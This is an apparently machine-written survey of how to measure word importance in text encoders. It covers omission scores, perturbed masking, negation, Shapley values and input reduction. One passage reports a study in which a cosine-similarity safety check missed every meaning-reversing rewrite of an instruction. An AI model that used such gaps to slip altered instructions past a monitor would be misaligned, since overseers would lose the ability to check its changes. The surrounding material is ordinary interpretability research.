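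Unlike TEXTUAL and LM, some encoders trained on text alone also favour the beginning. Goel, Lee and Ramchandran (2024), in *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, removed half the sentences of a document and compared its vector with the original. The median cosine similarity was 10.6% lower when they removed the first half than when they removed the second. *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) compares whole texts with their parts. In one dataset, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large gave the full text a similarity of 0.87 with its opening segment and 0.73 with its final segment. Both studies used whole passages, so the size of the effect for single words is unclear, but they make it unlikely that TEXTUAL's bias toward later words is a general feature of deletion scores.

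### Contexts that activate single dimensions

The last analysis in the 2017 article doesn't delete any words. It asks how closely each dimension of the hidden state follows the words and grammatical roles in the input. The researchers recorded the value of every dimension after every word and divided each dimension's values into 20 bins of equal frequency. They then computed the mutual information between the bin A and the context C:

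I(A; C) = Σ p(a, c) × log [p(a, c) / (p(a) × p(c))]

The sum runs over all combinations of a bin a and a context c. Mutual information is zero if the context doesn't help predict the bin. With two equally common contexts and two bins that match them perfectly, it is log 2 ≈ 0.69.

Kádár and colleagues used six kinds of context: the current word, the last two words, the last three words, and the grammatical roles of the words in each of these. After "the black dog", for example, the three-word context is the whole phrase, and the corresponding role context is determiner, adjectival modifier, root. They took the median over all dimensions of each network and compared the networks by the log ratio of their medians. They repeated the comparison on 5,000 random resamples to measure its uncertainty.

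The log ratio of TEXTUAL to VISUAL was much higher for role contexts than for word contexts, and the resampled values didn't overlap. So compared with VISUAL, the dimensions of TEXTUAL follow patterns of grammatical roles more closely than particular words. Kádár reports that Poerner and colleagues reproduced this contrast on IMAGINET in 2018 with a different method, which searches for inputs that maximise a dimension's value.

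This is better evidence for a difference in syntax than the omission scores are, because it uses intact captions, so sentences broken by deleting a word can't cause it, and it doesn't depend on the final state alone. However, some roles are closely tied to particular words. "The" is nearly always a determiner, so a dimension that responds only to "the" also has mutual information with the determiner role. Showing that a dimension follows the role itself would require testing it on different words in the same role.

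The two analyses agree less well on LM and TEXTUAL. TEXTUAL leans slightly towards content words when measured by omission scores, but slightly towards grammatical patterns when measured by mutual information. Both differences are small, and they need not conflict, because a network can depend heavily on nouns and still represent which roles they fill.

Individual dimensions also look more alike across the two networks than the medians suggest. For each network, the researchers picked the dimension with the highest mutual information with three-role contexts and listed the phrases that activate it most. These include "person rides a" and "man carrying a" in TEXTUAL, and "man riding a" and "man wearing a" in VISUAL. The pattern is less clear in VISUAL, where only two of the top five phrases fit it.

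### How far "form against function" follows

The article concludes that VISUAL depends selectively on word classes and roles that carry meaning, and that TEXTUAL is more sensitive to syntactic features. The claim about VISUAL is too broad, because verbs carry meaning but score low. Prepositions also score low, although they can change what a picture shows, as in "a cat on a table" and "a cat under a table". VISUAL's scores therefore seem to separate words for visible things and their properties from all other words. This distinction is narrower than one between meaning and form, and it fits the image vectors that VISUAL learned to predict.

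An even spread of scores doesn't by itself show that TEXTUAL tracks syntax, since a network that depends on recent words of any kind would also have fairly even averages. Deleting "a" from "on a bed" removes little meaning but leaves a sequence that is rare in captions, which probably affects a language model's state. The score therefore does reflect grammatical form, but it measures the effect of an error, not necessarily what "a" contributes to an intact sentence. Replacing "a" with "the" would keep the caption grammatical and show how much TEXTUAL's state depends on the choice of determiner.

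The captions also limit the conclusion. They are short descriptions of visible scenes, mostly in the present tense, and rarely contain the negations, conditions or reported claims in which function words change the meaning most. Even if a network represented such words well, tests on these captions would rarely show it.

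## Content words, function words and syntax in transformer encoders

In the Tilburg experiments, nouns had high omission scores and function words low ones in a network that predicted images, while scores in the language models were more even. Those networks all learned only from captions, whereas transformer sentence encoders learn from more varied text, usually in two stages. A model such as BERT first learns to predict hidden words. Contrastive training then turns it into a sentence encoder by moving the vectors of matching sentences closer together and those of other sentences further apart. The second stage usually makes the encoder depend more on informative words, many of which are nouns.

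### Implicit word weighting

Older methods often built sentence vectors by adding up word vectors, with larger weights for rare words. Contrastive encoders contain no such weights. Kurita, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Learning-based Sentence Encoders Implicitly Weight Informative Words*, tested whether they learn something similar anyway. They measured how informative a word w is by its information gain:

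KL(w) = Σ P(v | w) × log [P(v | w) / P(v)]

Here P(v) is the share of word v in the whole collection of sentences, P(v | w) is its share in sentences that contain w, and the sum is over all words v. Suppose, with invented numbers, that football words make up 2% of all words but 20% of the words in sentences with "goalkeeper". If we sort all words into just two groups, football words and other words, the information gain of "goalkeeper" is 0.2 × log(0.2/0.02) + 0.8 × log(0.8/0.98) ≈ 0.30. In sentences with "the", the share of football words stays close to 2%, so the information gain of "the" is close to zero.

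Contrastive training should favour words with a high information gain. If one sentence contains "goalkeeper", a matching sentence probably contains other football words, while a random sentence follows the general word frequencies. The more these two distributions differ, the higher the information gain of "goalkeeper" and the more it helps to distinguish a matching sentence from a random one. Kurita and colleagues derive this link mathematically, but they use the dot product instead of the cosine and ignore how attention mixes words.

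The researchers used integrated gradients to measure how much weight an encoder gives each word. This method starts with padding tokens in place of all the words and moves gradually towards the real word vectors, adding up how strongly each word's vector affects the sentence vector along the way. They combined the results into one number per word and divided it by the sentence's average. They repeated the analysis with scores based on Shapley values, which average a word's effect over many combinations of the other words.

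Neither method deletes a single word from an otherwise intact sentence, so the results are only indirect evidence about omission scores. Integrated gradients also count contributions that lengthen the sentence vector without changing its direction, which cosine distance does not measure.

The researchers then used information gain to predict the weights in 3,000 sentences from a benchmark for sentence similarity. The table gives the share of variance explained (R² × 100) and the slope of the regression line (also × 100), before and after contrastive training:

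| Original model and pooling | Encoder after training | R² before | R² after | Slope before | Slope after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, classification token | unsupervised SimCSE | 0.0 | 32.4 | 0.2 | 17.3 |
| BERT, average | SBERT | 24.4 | 22.9 | 7.9 | 16.1 |
| RoBERTa, average | SRoBERTa | 4.2 | 31.4 | 5.5 | 24.0 |
| MPNet, average | all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.6 | 21.6 | −2.6 | 21.0 |

Unsupervised SimCSE encodes each sentence twice, randomly switching off parts of the network each time, and trains the model to treat the two vectors as a match. BERT's classification token shows a relation between a word's weight and its information gain only after this training. Averaged BERT already showed the relation, and training that model into SBERT lowered R² slightly but doubled the slope. SBERT's weights therefore follow information gain no more closely than averaged BERT's do, but they differ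 more between informative and uninformative words.

In "a young child is riding a horse", SimCSE gives more weight than BERT to "child" and "horse" and less to "is". This looks as if SimCSE favors content words over function words, but Kurita and colleagues leave a comparison of word classes for future work. Function words are very frequent and have low information gain, so an encoder could produce the same pattern by weighting words by frequency, without distinguishing word classes. Information gain also leaves at least two thirds of the variance in word weights unexplained. Because each word has only one information gain value, it can't explain why the same word gets different weights in different sentences.

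### Nouns, verbs and grammatical roles

In *Representation biases in sentence transformers*, Nikolaev and Padó (2023) compared sentence parts more directly, using sets of sentences with controlled words and structures. The cosine similarity between two sentences' vectors depended more on whether the sentences had the same noun participants than on whether they shared a predicate, long noun modifiers or adjuncts (optional phrases such as "in the morning"). Which participant had which role mattered little. This suggests that "the nurse thanked the pilot" should be closer to "the pilot ignored the nurse" than to "the tailor thanked the baker".

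Verbs also scored low in the image-predicting network, possibly because it learned to predict image vectors. Sentence transformers aren't trained to do this, so the greater weight they give nouns needs another explanation. *What Makes Sentences Semantically Related* (2021) found that related nouns in two sentences raise human ratings of relatedness much more than related words of any other class, though nouns' lead over verbs, adjectives and adverbs is smaller among more closely related pairs. An encoder that learns to match related texts may therefore give nouns more weight partly because they're good evidence of relatedness.

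Newer encoders often start from a large language model instead of BERT. *A Text is Worth Several Tokens* (Nie, Zhang and Wu, 2024) examines eight such encoders, built on models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters. A language model predicts the next token by comparing its last hidden state with a vector for every token in its vocabulary. Nie and colleagues made the same comparison using the encoder's vector for a text, and listed the tokens that matched best. For "What diseases are parrots prone to?", these included "disease", "birds" and the word fragment "suscept".

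They then compared the encoders with the original language models on a sentence about a video game's release. The original models' vectors matched many uninformative tokens such as "and" and "the", while the encoders' vectors matched words such as "game" and "November". In most of the encoders, the largest change from the original model was a decrease along the direction with the most variance. Adjusting this direction alone made the vectors match key words. The preference for content words may therefore depend partly on this one direction, which is another reason to compute omission scores with and without it.

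These matches don't establish which words the vector depends on. "Birds" can't be deleted from the question about parrots because it doesn't occur there, and "disease" might still match if the word were deleted but "prone to" remained.

### Deleting whole word classes

An experiment with language models did delete words by class. O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, trained models with the GPT-2 design on Wikipedia. The models predicted words from the preceding text, in which the researchers had changed a stretch of 512 tokens. For each change they trained a new model, and computed the share of useful information that the change removed:

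information lost = (loss with changed text − loss with full text) / (loss without that text − loss with full text)

Suppose the average loss is 3.00 with the full text, 3.10 without the 512 tokens and 3.02 when only their nouns remain. Keeping only the nouns then removes 0.02/0.10 = 20% of the information those tokens provide.

This was the result for keeping only nouns, measured on the first 256 tokens after the changed stretch. Keeping nouns and verbs lost 13%, and keeping only function words lost considerably more than either. On the next 256 tokens, models given only content words did better than models given the full text. O'Connor and Andreas suspect that the shorter text reduced overfitting, meaning that the models memorised less of their training data.

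The results were quite different when a model was trained on normal text and words were deleted only during testing. Deleting a word class then did much more damage, even where the same deletion had removed no useful information before. A model can therefore depend on function words because it was trained on normal text, even if it could have learned to do without them. Omission scores come from this second situation, since the encoder has normally been trained on intact sentences.

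The experiment concerns text some distance before the predicted word. Function words could matter much more within the same sentence, where they determine which word forms can follow.

### Perturbed masking

Transformers may still represent syntax even though the similarity of sentence vectors depends so little on grammatical roles. An omission score gives each word a single number, which doesn't show which other words its deletion affected. Suppose that deleting "black" changes only the vector of "dog", and deleting "is" changes only that of "running". If both changes turn the average vector equally far, the two words get the same score, even though they are grammatically linked to different words.

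Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbed Masking*, measured the effect of each word on every other word in BERT. To find how much "black" affects "dog" in "the black dog is running":

1. Replace "dog" with the mask token, encode the sentence and keep the vector at the masked position.
2. Replace "black" with the mask token as well, encode the sentence again and keep the vector at the position of "dog".
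3. Compute the distance between the two vectors.

In symbols, the impact of word j on word i is

f(i, j) = d(H(S without i) at position i, H(S without i and j) at position i)

where H gives BERT's token vectors, "without" means masked and d is a distance. Masking "dog" first matters because its vector would otherwise contain the word itself. With "dog" hidden, the vector at its position depends on what the other words imply about it.

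Repeating this for all pairs gives the impact matrix, a table with one row and one column per word. A five-word sentence needs 15 encodings, five with one mask and ten with two, compared with six for omission scores. If the tokenizer splits a word into several pieces, the method masks all of them together.

Wu and colleagues turned the matrix into a syntactic tree with the Eisner algorithm, which finds the set of links with the highest total impact. Every word except the root gets exactly one head, the word it depends on, and no two links may cross. For the example sentence, a good matrix would link "the" and "black" to "dog", and "dog" and "is" to "running". The researchers supplied the correct root because the matrix doesn't indicate it, and did the same for all baselines.

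They compared the trees with two treebanks, collections of sentences with grammatical analyses. PUD has 1,000 English sentences, and WSJ10 has 7,422 newspaper sentences of at most ten words. The table gives the percentage of words that received the correct head:

| Method | PUD | WSJ10 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, Euclidean distance, Eisner algorithm | 41.7 | 58.6 |
| BERT, change in probability of the hidden word, Eisner algorithm | 34.1 | 52.7 |
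| BERT, Euclidean distance, crossing links allowed | 33.2 | 51.5 |
| Right chain: the next word is always the head | 35.0 | 49.5 |
| BERT with random weights, best method | 10.2 | 16.9 |

The algorithm builds a tree from any matrix, so the comparison with random weights is essential. It shows that training gave BERT's vectors information about syntax. However, BERT beats the right chain by only 6.7 points on PUD, and only with one of the three combinations of measure and algorithm. Wu and colleagues conclude that the relations BERT has learned are mostly simple and local.

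Some of the errors are differences in convention. In "It closed on Sunday", the method makes "on" the head of "on Sunday", while the treebank makes "Sunday" the head. When the researchers ignored the direction of each link, BERT's score on PUD rose to 52.1 and the right chain's to 39.9, so the gap between them nearly doubled. High impact can also have causes other than syntax, since words that often occur together, such as "Capitol" and "Hill", help predict each other.

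The distance between vectors did better than the change in the hidden word's probability. A vector can change in ways that affect many possible words, not just the correct one, and these changes seem to contain some of the syntactic information.

The results of perturbed masking and the noun experiments are compatible because they concern different vectors. BERT's token vectors can encode which words belong together even if a trained encoder's sentence vector is almost the same for "the nurse thanked the pilot" and "the pilot thanked the nurse". To find out where the information is lost, a researcher could compute the impact matrix for BERT and for a sentence encoder trained from it. If the sentence encoder's matrix matched the treebank less well, that would suggest that contrastive training had weakened the syntactic links. If it matched equally well, the loss would more likely come from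 pooling.

### Function words absorb the topic

Attention also moves content between words, so the last-layer vector of "the" represents more than the word itself. In *The Changing Geometry of Grammar*, Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues (2026) tested how much function words reveal about a text's topic. They used 928 medical abstracts from 15 specialties, such as oncology and cardiology, and two encoders, ModernBERT and bigbird-roberta-large.

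One study trained a simple classifier at each layer to predict an abstract's specialty from the average vector of its function words (determiners, prepositions and pronouns), and did the same for its content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs). In the early layers, the classifier predicted the specialty well from content words but much worse from function words. Around layer 19, the predictions from function words improved sharply and became almost as good as those from content words.

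A pronoun or determiner contains no information about cardiology by itself, so the later layers must have added it from other words. Vallisa and colleagues interpret this as a function word taking on the meaning of the phrase it governs, as "the" might take on the meaning of "heart" in "the heart". The experiment doesn't show that the information comes from that phrase, because an encoder can spread the topic of an abstract to all its tokens. The experiment also averages many function words from a whole abstract, so a single "the" in a short sentence may contain much less information.

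If a researcher leaves the vector of "dog" out of the average without re-encoding the sentence, the vectors of "the" and "black" may still contain information about "dog" that they absorbed during encoding. Deleting "dog" from the input removes this information too, except for what the remaining words imply. The difference between the two measurements therefore depends partly on how much information about "dog" the other vectors absorbed.

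By the last layer, the vector of a function word such as "the" may contain a lot of information, but much of it is absorbed from other words in the sentence. Those words remain when "the" is deleted, so the sentence vector may barely change direction. The word can therefore have a low omission score even if its vector contained a lot of information.

Absorption does not erase the difference between word classes either. Vallisa and colleagues described each token by how its nearest neighbours change from layer to layer and by the number of dimensions in which the vectors around it vary. A classifier using only these features, combined across two encoders and two language models, distinguished function words from content words with 87.8% accuracy, compared with 59.3% when the features were shuffled.

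### Small words that change the claim

Low scores for determiners do little harm to the idea that omission scores reflect meaning, since "the" often contributes little. "Not", "only" and "every" are harder cases. They are short and frequent, but they determine what a sentence claims:

| Full sentence | After deletion | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The drug is not safe. | The drug is safe. | the claim is reversed |
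| Only nurses may enter. | Nurses may enter. | the sentence no longer excludes anyone |
| Every student passed. | Student passed. | the grammar breaks |
| She does not have any allergies. | She does have any allergies. | "any" no longer fits |

Deleting "not" or "only" often leaves a grammatical sentence, so the score can mostly reflect the change in meaning rather than broken grammar. Replacing "every" with "no" is a better test than deleting it, because "No student passed" is grammatical and makes the opposite claim to "Every student passed".

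Contrastive training does little to make an encoder attend to "not". Sentences with "not" can be about anything, so the word should have a low information gain even though it reverses the claim. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) gives the related explanation that encoders learn the meaning of words from the words around them, and a sentence and its negation have nearly the same words. "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" therefore get similar vectors.

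The high similarity of one negated sentence in SONAR, mentioned earlier, fits this pattern. With the older encoder LASER, *COSTRA 1.0* (2019) reports an average cosine similarity of 0.902 between sentences and versions with the opposite meaning, but 0.827 between sentences and their paraphrases. Across the kinds of edit, average cosine similarity correlated at 0.934 with similarity in spelling. Most of the newer general-purpose encoders compared in *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) still fail a simple test of negation, in which a sentence should be much closer to one alternative than to another.

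#### How far different edits move the vector

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, examined a safety check that uses the encoder nomic-embed-text-v1.5 to compare an instruction with a rewritten version, and raises an alarm if their cosine similarity falls below 0.60. The check missed all 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. Replacing "withhold the study drug" with "administer the study drug" left the similarity at 0.9608, a cosine distance of 0.039.

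Frias also calculated how often a harmful edit moved the vector further than a faithful rewrite did. In this measure, 1 means always, 0 means never and 0.5 is what guessing would give. The second set of instructions came from a separate writing session:

| Edit | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker obligation, such as "must" to "should" | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| Changed quantity or unit | 0.160 | 0.067 |
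| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| Deleted constraint | 0.480 | 0.467 |

Negation was not the worst case. Changing "must" to "should" moved the vector less than every faithful rewrite in the first set.

In Frias's main comparison, reversing an instruction moved its vector less than completely rewriting it with the same meaning in all 180 cases, which covered nine encoder configurations and 20 original texts. This does not show that the encoders cannot represent a reversal, because a negation usually changes one or two words, while a faithful rewrite may replace nearly all of them. The reversed instructions shared about 72% of their distinct tokens with the original, and the rewrites shared about 6%.

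When Frias compared edits with similar overlap, reversals moved the vector further than restatements in 29 of 36 comparisons. The two best encoders placed a reversal further away than a paraphrase with equal overlap in 79% to 90% of cases. The encoder in the safety check performed close to chance. The samples are small (ten pairs per condition) and come from one project, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

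Omission scores avoid part of this problem, because every shortened sentence keeps all but one word. To judge the score of "not", a researcher should compare it with the scores of other single words rather than with the distance to a paraphrase.

#### A small change in a consistent direction

A small change in a vector can still contain clear information about negation. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) subtracts the vector of "X" from that of "not X" for many concepts, using a model that matches images and text. The average difference was 31% of the length of a text vector. If the two vectors are equally long, this corresponds to a cosine distance of only about 0.05 (half of 0.31 squared).

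However, the differences for different concepts had an average pairwise cosine similarity of 0.62, so adding "not" moved the vectors in a fairly consistent direction. The paper concludes that the model encodes negation, but that people use the vectors in a way that doesn't take advantage of it. Keeping the difference vector, as in the experiments on deleted colours and numbers, would show whether deleting "not" has a consistent effect even where its omission score is low.

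Further training can also make the distances reflect negation better. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* fine-tunes encoders, including MPNet, on groups of three sentences from a large language model. The groups cover negation and hedging, which teaches the encoder to separate "global warming is real" from statements that deny or weaken it. Such training could raise the omission scores of "not" and "may" without a change to the scoring method.

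### Concept separation curves

To find out whether an encoder responds to the meaning of "not" or just to an extra word, a researcher needs to compare "not" with a word that changes the meaning less. Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026), in *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, did this by inserting "not" at random places in English sentences and, separately, "a" or "the". In Dutch they used "niet" and the articles "de" and "het". They made up to three versions of each sentence for each kind of insertion.

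They computed the cosine similarity of every version to the original and plotted one smoothed curve for negations and one for articles. If an encoder responds to meaning, the curve for articles should lie close to 1 and the curve for negations further away. The overlap is the area shared by the two curves after each is scaled to a total area of 1, so it ranges from 0 for completely separate curves to 1 for identical ones. For example, suppose similarities fall into only two categories, above 0.95 and the rest. If 90% of article versions and 30% of negated versions are above 0.95, adding the smaller share in each category gives an overlap of 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4.

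| Encoder | Dutch skill descriptions | Dutch web texts, short | Dutch web texts, all lengths | English web texts, short | English web texts, all lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroNLP (Dutch BERT) | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| LaBSE (multilingual) | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| FastText (Dutch word vectors) | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| MPNet | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
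| TF-IDF (weighted word counts) | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.86 |

The Dutch model separates the two edits, negation and an extra article, best in Dutch, and the multilingual model separates them best in English. Most encoders separate them less well in longer texts. The overlap doesn't show which edit moved the vector further. With FastText, negated versions of the skill descriptions stayed closer to the original than versions with an extra article, but Keuren and colleagues consider the opposite desirable.

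TF-IDF separates the edits better than FastText and MPNet do on the skill descriptions, probably because "niet" and the articles have different weights. But TF-IDF only counts words and gives rarer ones more weight, so it cannot represent that "niet" reverses a claim. An encoder could also achieve a low overlap through word frequency, so separation should not be taken as evidence that it represents meaning.

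MPNet's curves also have a second peak near −1, so adding one word sometimes almost reversed the vector's direction. Keuren and colleagues attribute this to a strong sensitivity to token positions. The peak is hard to reconcile with the high similarities that other researchers find after small edits, so the experiment's set-up may be responsible.

Random insertion often breaks the grammar as well, and a misplaced "not" may be stranger than a misplaced "the". Deletion allows a cleaner comparison. Deleting the fourth word from "The shop is not open" or "The shop is now open" leaves the same grammatical sentence, "The shop is open". The original sentences also have the same length, and the deleted words are in the same position. If "not" scores no higher than "now" across many such pairs, the size of the omission score doesn't reflect the fact that "not" reverses the meaning.

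## Why deleting one word at a time misses redundancy and interaction

Deleting either "tiny" or "little" from "she bought a tiny little boat" barely changes the meaning, because the remaining word still describes the boat as small. Both words can therefore have low omission scores even if the sentence vector depends heavily on the boat being small. Leave-one-out deletion keeps all the other words in the sentence each time, so it cannot detect content that several words share.

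### The omission score as a marginal contribution

Let T be any subset of the words in sentence S, kept in their original order, and let v(T) be the cosine similarity between its representation and that of the full sentence:

v(T) = cos(h(T), h(S))

For the full set of words, v is 1. The omission score of word i is therefore

omission(i, S) = v(all) − v(all but i)

In game theory, such a difference is called a marginal contribution, the amount that a player adds to a group. If we build the sentence by adding one word at a time, the omission score is a word's marginal contribution when it is added last. We could also score a word by its contribution when it is added first, v(i alone) − v(empty).

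The Shapley value averages a word's contribution over all orders of arrival. For a sentence of n words, it is

φ(i) = Σ [|T|! × (n − |T| − 1)! / n!] × [v(T with i) − v(T)]

where the sum runs over all subsets T of the other words, and |T| is the number of words in T. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in T arrive before word i. The Shapley values of all the words add up to v(all) − v(empty), so they divide the whole similarity among the words. Omission scores have no fixed total.

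*Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* treats removing features individually and computing Shapley values as two ways to summarise the effect of removals. A researcher can therefore switch between them without changing the encoder, the method of removal or the distance.

### Two synonyms and a third word

In an invented example, an encoder adds up fixed word vectors for "tiny", "little" and "boat". "Tiny" and "little" both have the vector (1, 0) and "boat" has (0, 1), so the full vector is (2, 1). Deleting "tiny" leaves (1, 1), whose cosine with (2, 1) is 0.949, so the omission score of "tiny" is 1 − 0.949 = 0.051. "Little" has the same score. Deleting "boat" leaves (2, 0) and gives a score of 0.106, about twice as high. But deleting "tiny" and "little" together leaves (0, 1) and gives a score of 0.553.

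To compute the Shapley values, we also need a value for the empty set, which we set to 0. The table gives each word's contribution in all six orders of arrival:

| Order of arrival | "tiny" | "little" | "boat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| tiny, little, boat | 0.894 | 0 | 0.106 |
| tiny, boat, little | 0.894 | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| little, tiny, boat | 0 | 0.894 | 0.106 |
| little, boat, tiny | 0.051 | 0.894 | 0.054 |
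| boat, tiny, little | 0.501 | 0.051 | 0.447 |
| boat, little, tiny | 0.051 | 0.501 | 0.447 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.399 | 0.399 | 0.202 |

Shapley values reverse the omission ranking, with "boat" having the highest omission score but the lowest Shapley value. "Tiny" contributes 0.894 when it is added first, 0.501 when only "boat" is already present, and nothing when only "little" is already present.

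### Words that matter only together

Other words have the opposite relation. In "sells hot dogs", deleting either "hot" or "dogs" removes the reference to the food. Suppose an encoder gives v = 0.6 to any subset with "sells" and adds 0.4 only if both "hot" and "dogs" are present. This is a simplification, since a real encoder would also respond to "dogs" alone.

The omission scores are then 0.6 for "sells" and 0.4 each for "hot" and "dogs", so they add up to 1.4. Leave-one-out counts the pair's contribution twice, once for each word. The Shapley values are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, because each word of the pair contributes 0.4 in half of the orders and nothing in the other half.

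Neither set of numbers shows that "hot" and "dogs" depend on each other. Two unrelated words could have the same omission scores or the same Shapley values. To find the connection, a researcher has to delete both words at once and compare the result with the two single deletions:

| Pair | Sum of the two omission scores | Score for deleting both | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "tiny" and "little" | 0.103 | 0.553 | +0.450 |
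| "hot" and "dogs" | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.4 |

A positive difference suggests that the words can stand in for each other, and a negative one suggests that they work only together. However, cosine distances don't add exactly, even for unrelated words. With five word vectors of equal length at right angles to each other, deleting one word scores 0.106 and deleting two scores 0.225, about 0.014 more than the sum of two single deletions. A researcher should therefore compare a pair's difference with those of other pairs from the same sentence, not with zero.

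The difference for "tiny" and "little" is large partly because cosine distance grows roughly with the square of the angle when the angle is small. But the redundancy remains when we measure the angle instead. Deleting one of the two words turns the vector by 18 degrees, and deleting both turns it by 63.

### Which ranking to use

To shorten the sentence by one word, use the omission scores, which correctly show that either "tiny" or "little" can go. The Shapley values are more useful for finding which words account for the direction of the vector, but they don't predict the effect of any particular deletion. "Tiny" has a Shapley value of 0.399, but removing it lowers the similarity by only 0.051.

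Shapley values also may not rank words by their importance to a reader, who would probably consider "boat" the most important word here. "Tiny" and "little" have higher values because two of the three word vectors point in their direction, which brings the sentence vector closer to them.

The value for the empty set is partly a convention. Many encoders produce a vector for an empty text from their special tokens, and that vector's similarity to the full sentence need not be zero. If the similarity were 0.3 instead of zero, all three Shapley values in the example would fall by 0.1. In general, each value falls by v(empty)/n, so the ranking stays the same.

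*Explaining by Removing* calls the Shapley value the most complete summary of how a model works, because it follows from desirable mathematical properties. The paper also concedes that people can find the values hard to interpret and that different versions may be needed to reflect causal relationships in the data. Even fast approximations are considerably slower than the simplest removal methods.

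An exact calculation requires encoding every subset of the words. A 20-word sentence has 2²⁰ subsets, about a million, while leave-one-out needs 21 encodings. Researchers therefore usually average over a random sample of orders. Each order requires up to 20 encodings, so a thousand orders require up to 20,000.

Shapley values depend on even less natural inputs than omission scores do, because they give every subset size the same total weight. In a 20-word sentence, deleting a word from the intact sentence gets a twentieth of the weight, and half the weight goes to fragments with at most nine other words. *Robust Infidelity* (2023) masked more and more tokens in BERT and RoBERTa and averaged the token vectors of the second-to-last layer. The more tokens it masked, the further the averages moved from those of the original texts, and the effect differed substantially between the two models.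 A Shapley value may therefore credit redundant words more fairly but reveal less about how the encoder treats ordinary sentences.

### Deleting pairs and phrases

Deleting pairs is a compromise between deleting single words and deleting every combination of words. A 20-word sentence has 190 pairs, so encoding the full sentence, every single deletion and every pair deletion takes 211 encodings. Pair deletions can reveal redundancy between two synonyms but not among three. If the sentence also contained "small", deleting any two of the three synonyms would leave the third to convey the same meaning.

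Repeated mentions cause the same problem in longer texts. If a document names a disease ten times, deleting one mention should change the document's representation little. *MDERank*, the method for finding key phrases, avoids this by masking every occurrence of a phrase at once. But it masks only exact repetitions, so it misses any synonyms or pronouns that refer to the disease.

Phrases are natural units to delete because their words often work together. Deleting "with a laptop computer" from "a baby sits on a bed with a laptop computer" leaves a grammatical caption, whereas deleting only "with" breaks the grammar. A 20-word sentence has 209 contiguous stretches of words shorter than the whole sentence, and a parser can narrow these to grammatical phrases. Longer phrases tend to get higher scores because deleting them removes more of the sentence, so a phrase's score is best compared with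 scores for other stretches of the same length.

### The smallest set that changes a decision

Li and colleagues looked for the smallest set of words whose removal changes a classifier's label. This can find redundant words because it has to remove all of them before the label changes. An exact search may have to test every combination, which is impossible for long texts, so they trained a second network to find an approximate solution. It works like this:

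1. The network goes through the text and decides for each word whether to keep or remove it, using the classifier's representation of that word.
2. The classifier, which stays unchanged throughout, labels the remaining text.
3. If the label has changed, the network receives a reward of 1 divided by the number of removed words. Otherwise the reward is zero.
4. Training makes decisions that led to high rewards more likely. This is reinforcement learning.

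Removing two words to change the label thus gives a reward of 0.5, and removing ten gives 0.1. A further term favours removing contiguous phrases by subtracting a small penalty γ each time the network switches between keeping and removing words within a sentence. Removing three adjacent words in the middle of a sentence lowers the reward by 2γ, while removing three separate ones lowers it by 6γ.

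Li and colleagues tried the method on hotel reviews from TripAdvisor, where guests rate aspects such as service and location from 1 to 5. The reviews average 120 words. Ratings for different aspects tend to agree, so for each aspect they selected the 50,000 reviews in which its rating deviated most from the others. They compared a bidirectional LSTM with a memory network, which uses attention to weight words and sentences.

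In the sample reviews Li and colleagues printed, the removed words were mostly opinions about the aspect in question. For the LSTM, the method had to remove more words and sometimes removed passages about other aspects. They conclude that the memory network is the better sentiment model.

The evidence for this is thin. It consists of four reviews, and the search may have returned a larger set only because it failed to find a smaller one. The LSTM was also a weak classifier, with accuracies from 29.8% for rooms to 51.4% for location. A simple classifier based on individual words did better on all four aspects.

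For sentence vectors, a researcher can look for the smallest set of words whose deletion pushes the similarity below a threshold, rather than the smallest set that changes a label. Which words are in that set depends on the threshold. In the boat example, deleting "boat" is enough to get below 0.9, but getting below 0.5 requires deleting "tiny" and "little" instead.

### Input reduction

Input reduction repeatedly deletes the least important word for as long as the prediction stays the same, leaving a shorter input to examine. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, expected the remaining words to be the important ones. They measured a word's importance by how much the probability of the original prediction fell without it, and recomputed this after every deletion. To save time, they estimated the fall from the gradient, which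 selected the same words as deleting each one in turn. They also followed several possible deletions at each step to find the shortest input that kept the prediction.

On average, only 2.3 words remained for answering questions about a paragraph (SQuAD), 1.5 for deciding whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) and 2.3 for answering questions about an image (VQA). One SQuAD model still gave the right answer when the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was cut to "did", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

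People could not do the same. Feng and colleagues took 200 examples per task that the model had answered correctly and showed the originals to one group of crowd workers and the reduced versions to another. These are the workers' scores, in percent:

| Task | Original | Reduced |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.6 | 31.7 |
| SNLI, the sentence follows | 76.4 | 27.7 |
| SNLI, neither follows nor contradicts | 55.4 | 52.7 |
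| SNLI, contradiction | 76.2 | 60.6 |
| VQA | 76.1 | 40.6 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that the reduced inputs lack the information needed for any prediction. Most of the table fits this conclusion, but accuracy on contradictions remained well above the one-third expected from guessing. The "neither" row may have changed little because people probably choose that answer when a sentence makes no sense.

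#### Why the remaining words are not the high-scoring ones

Leave-one-out usually highlights words that seem sensible to people, but input reduction leaves words that don't. One reason Feng and colleagues give is that models are overconfident. Training rewards a model for being certain about normal inputs but never teaches it to be uncertain about nonsense.

Importance scores change after a deletion. In "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?", "advertisement" was the most important word at the second step of the reduction but the least important after one more deletion.

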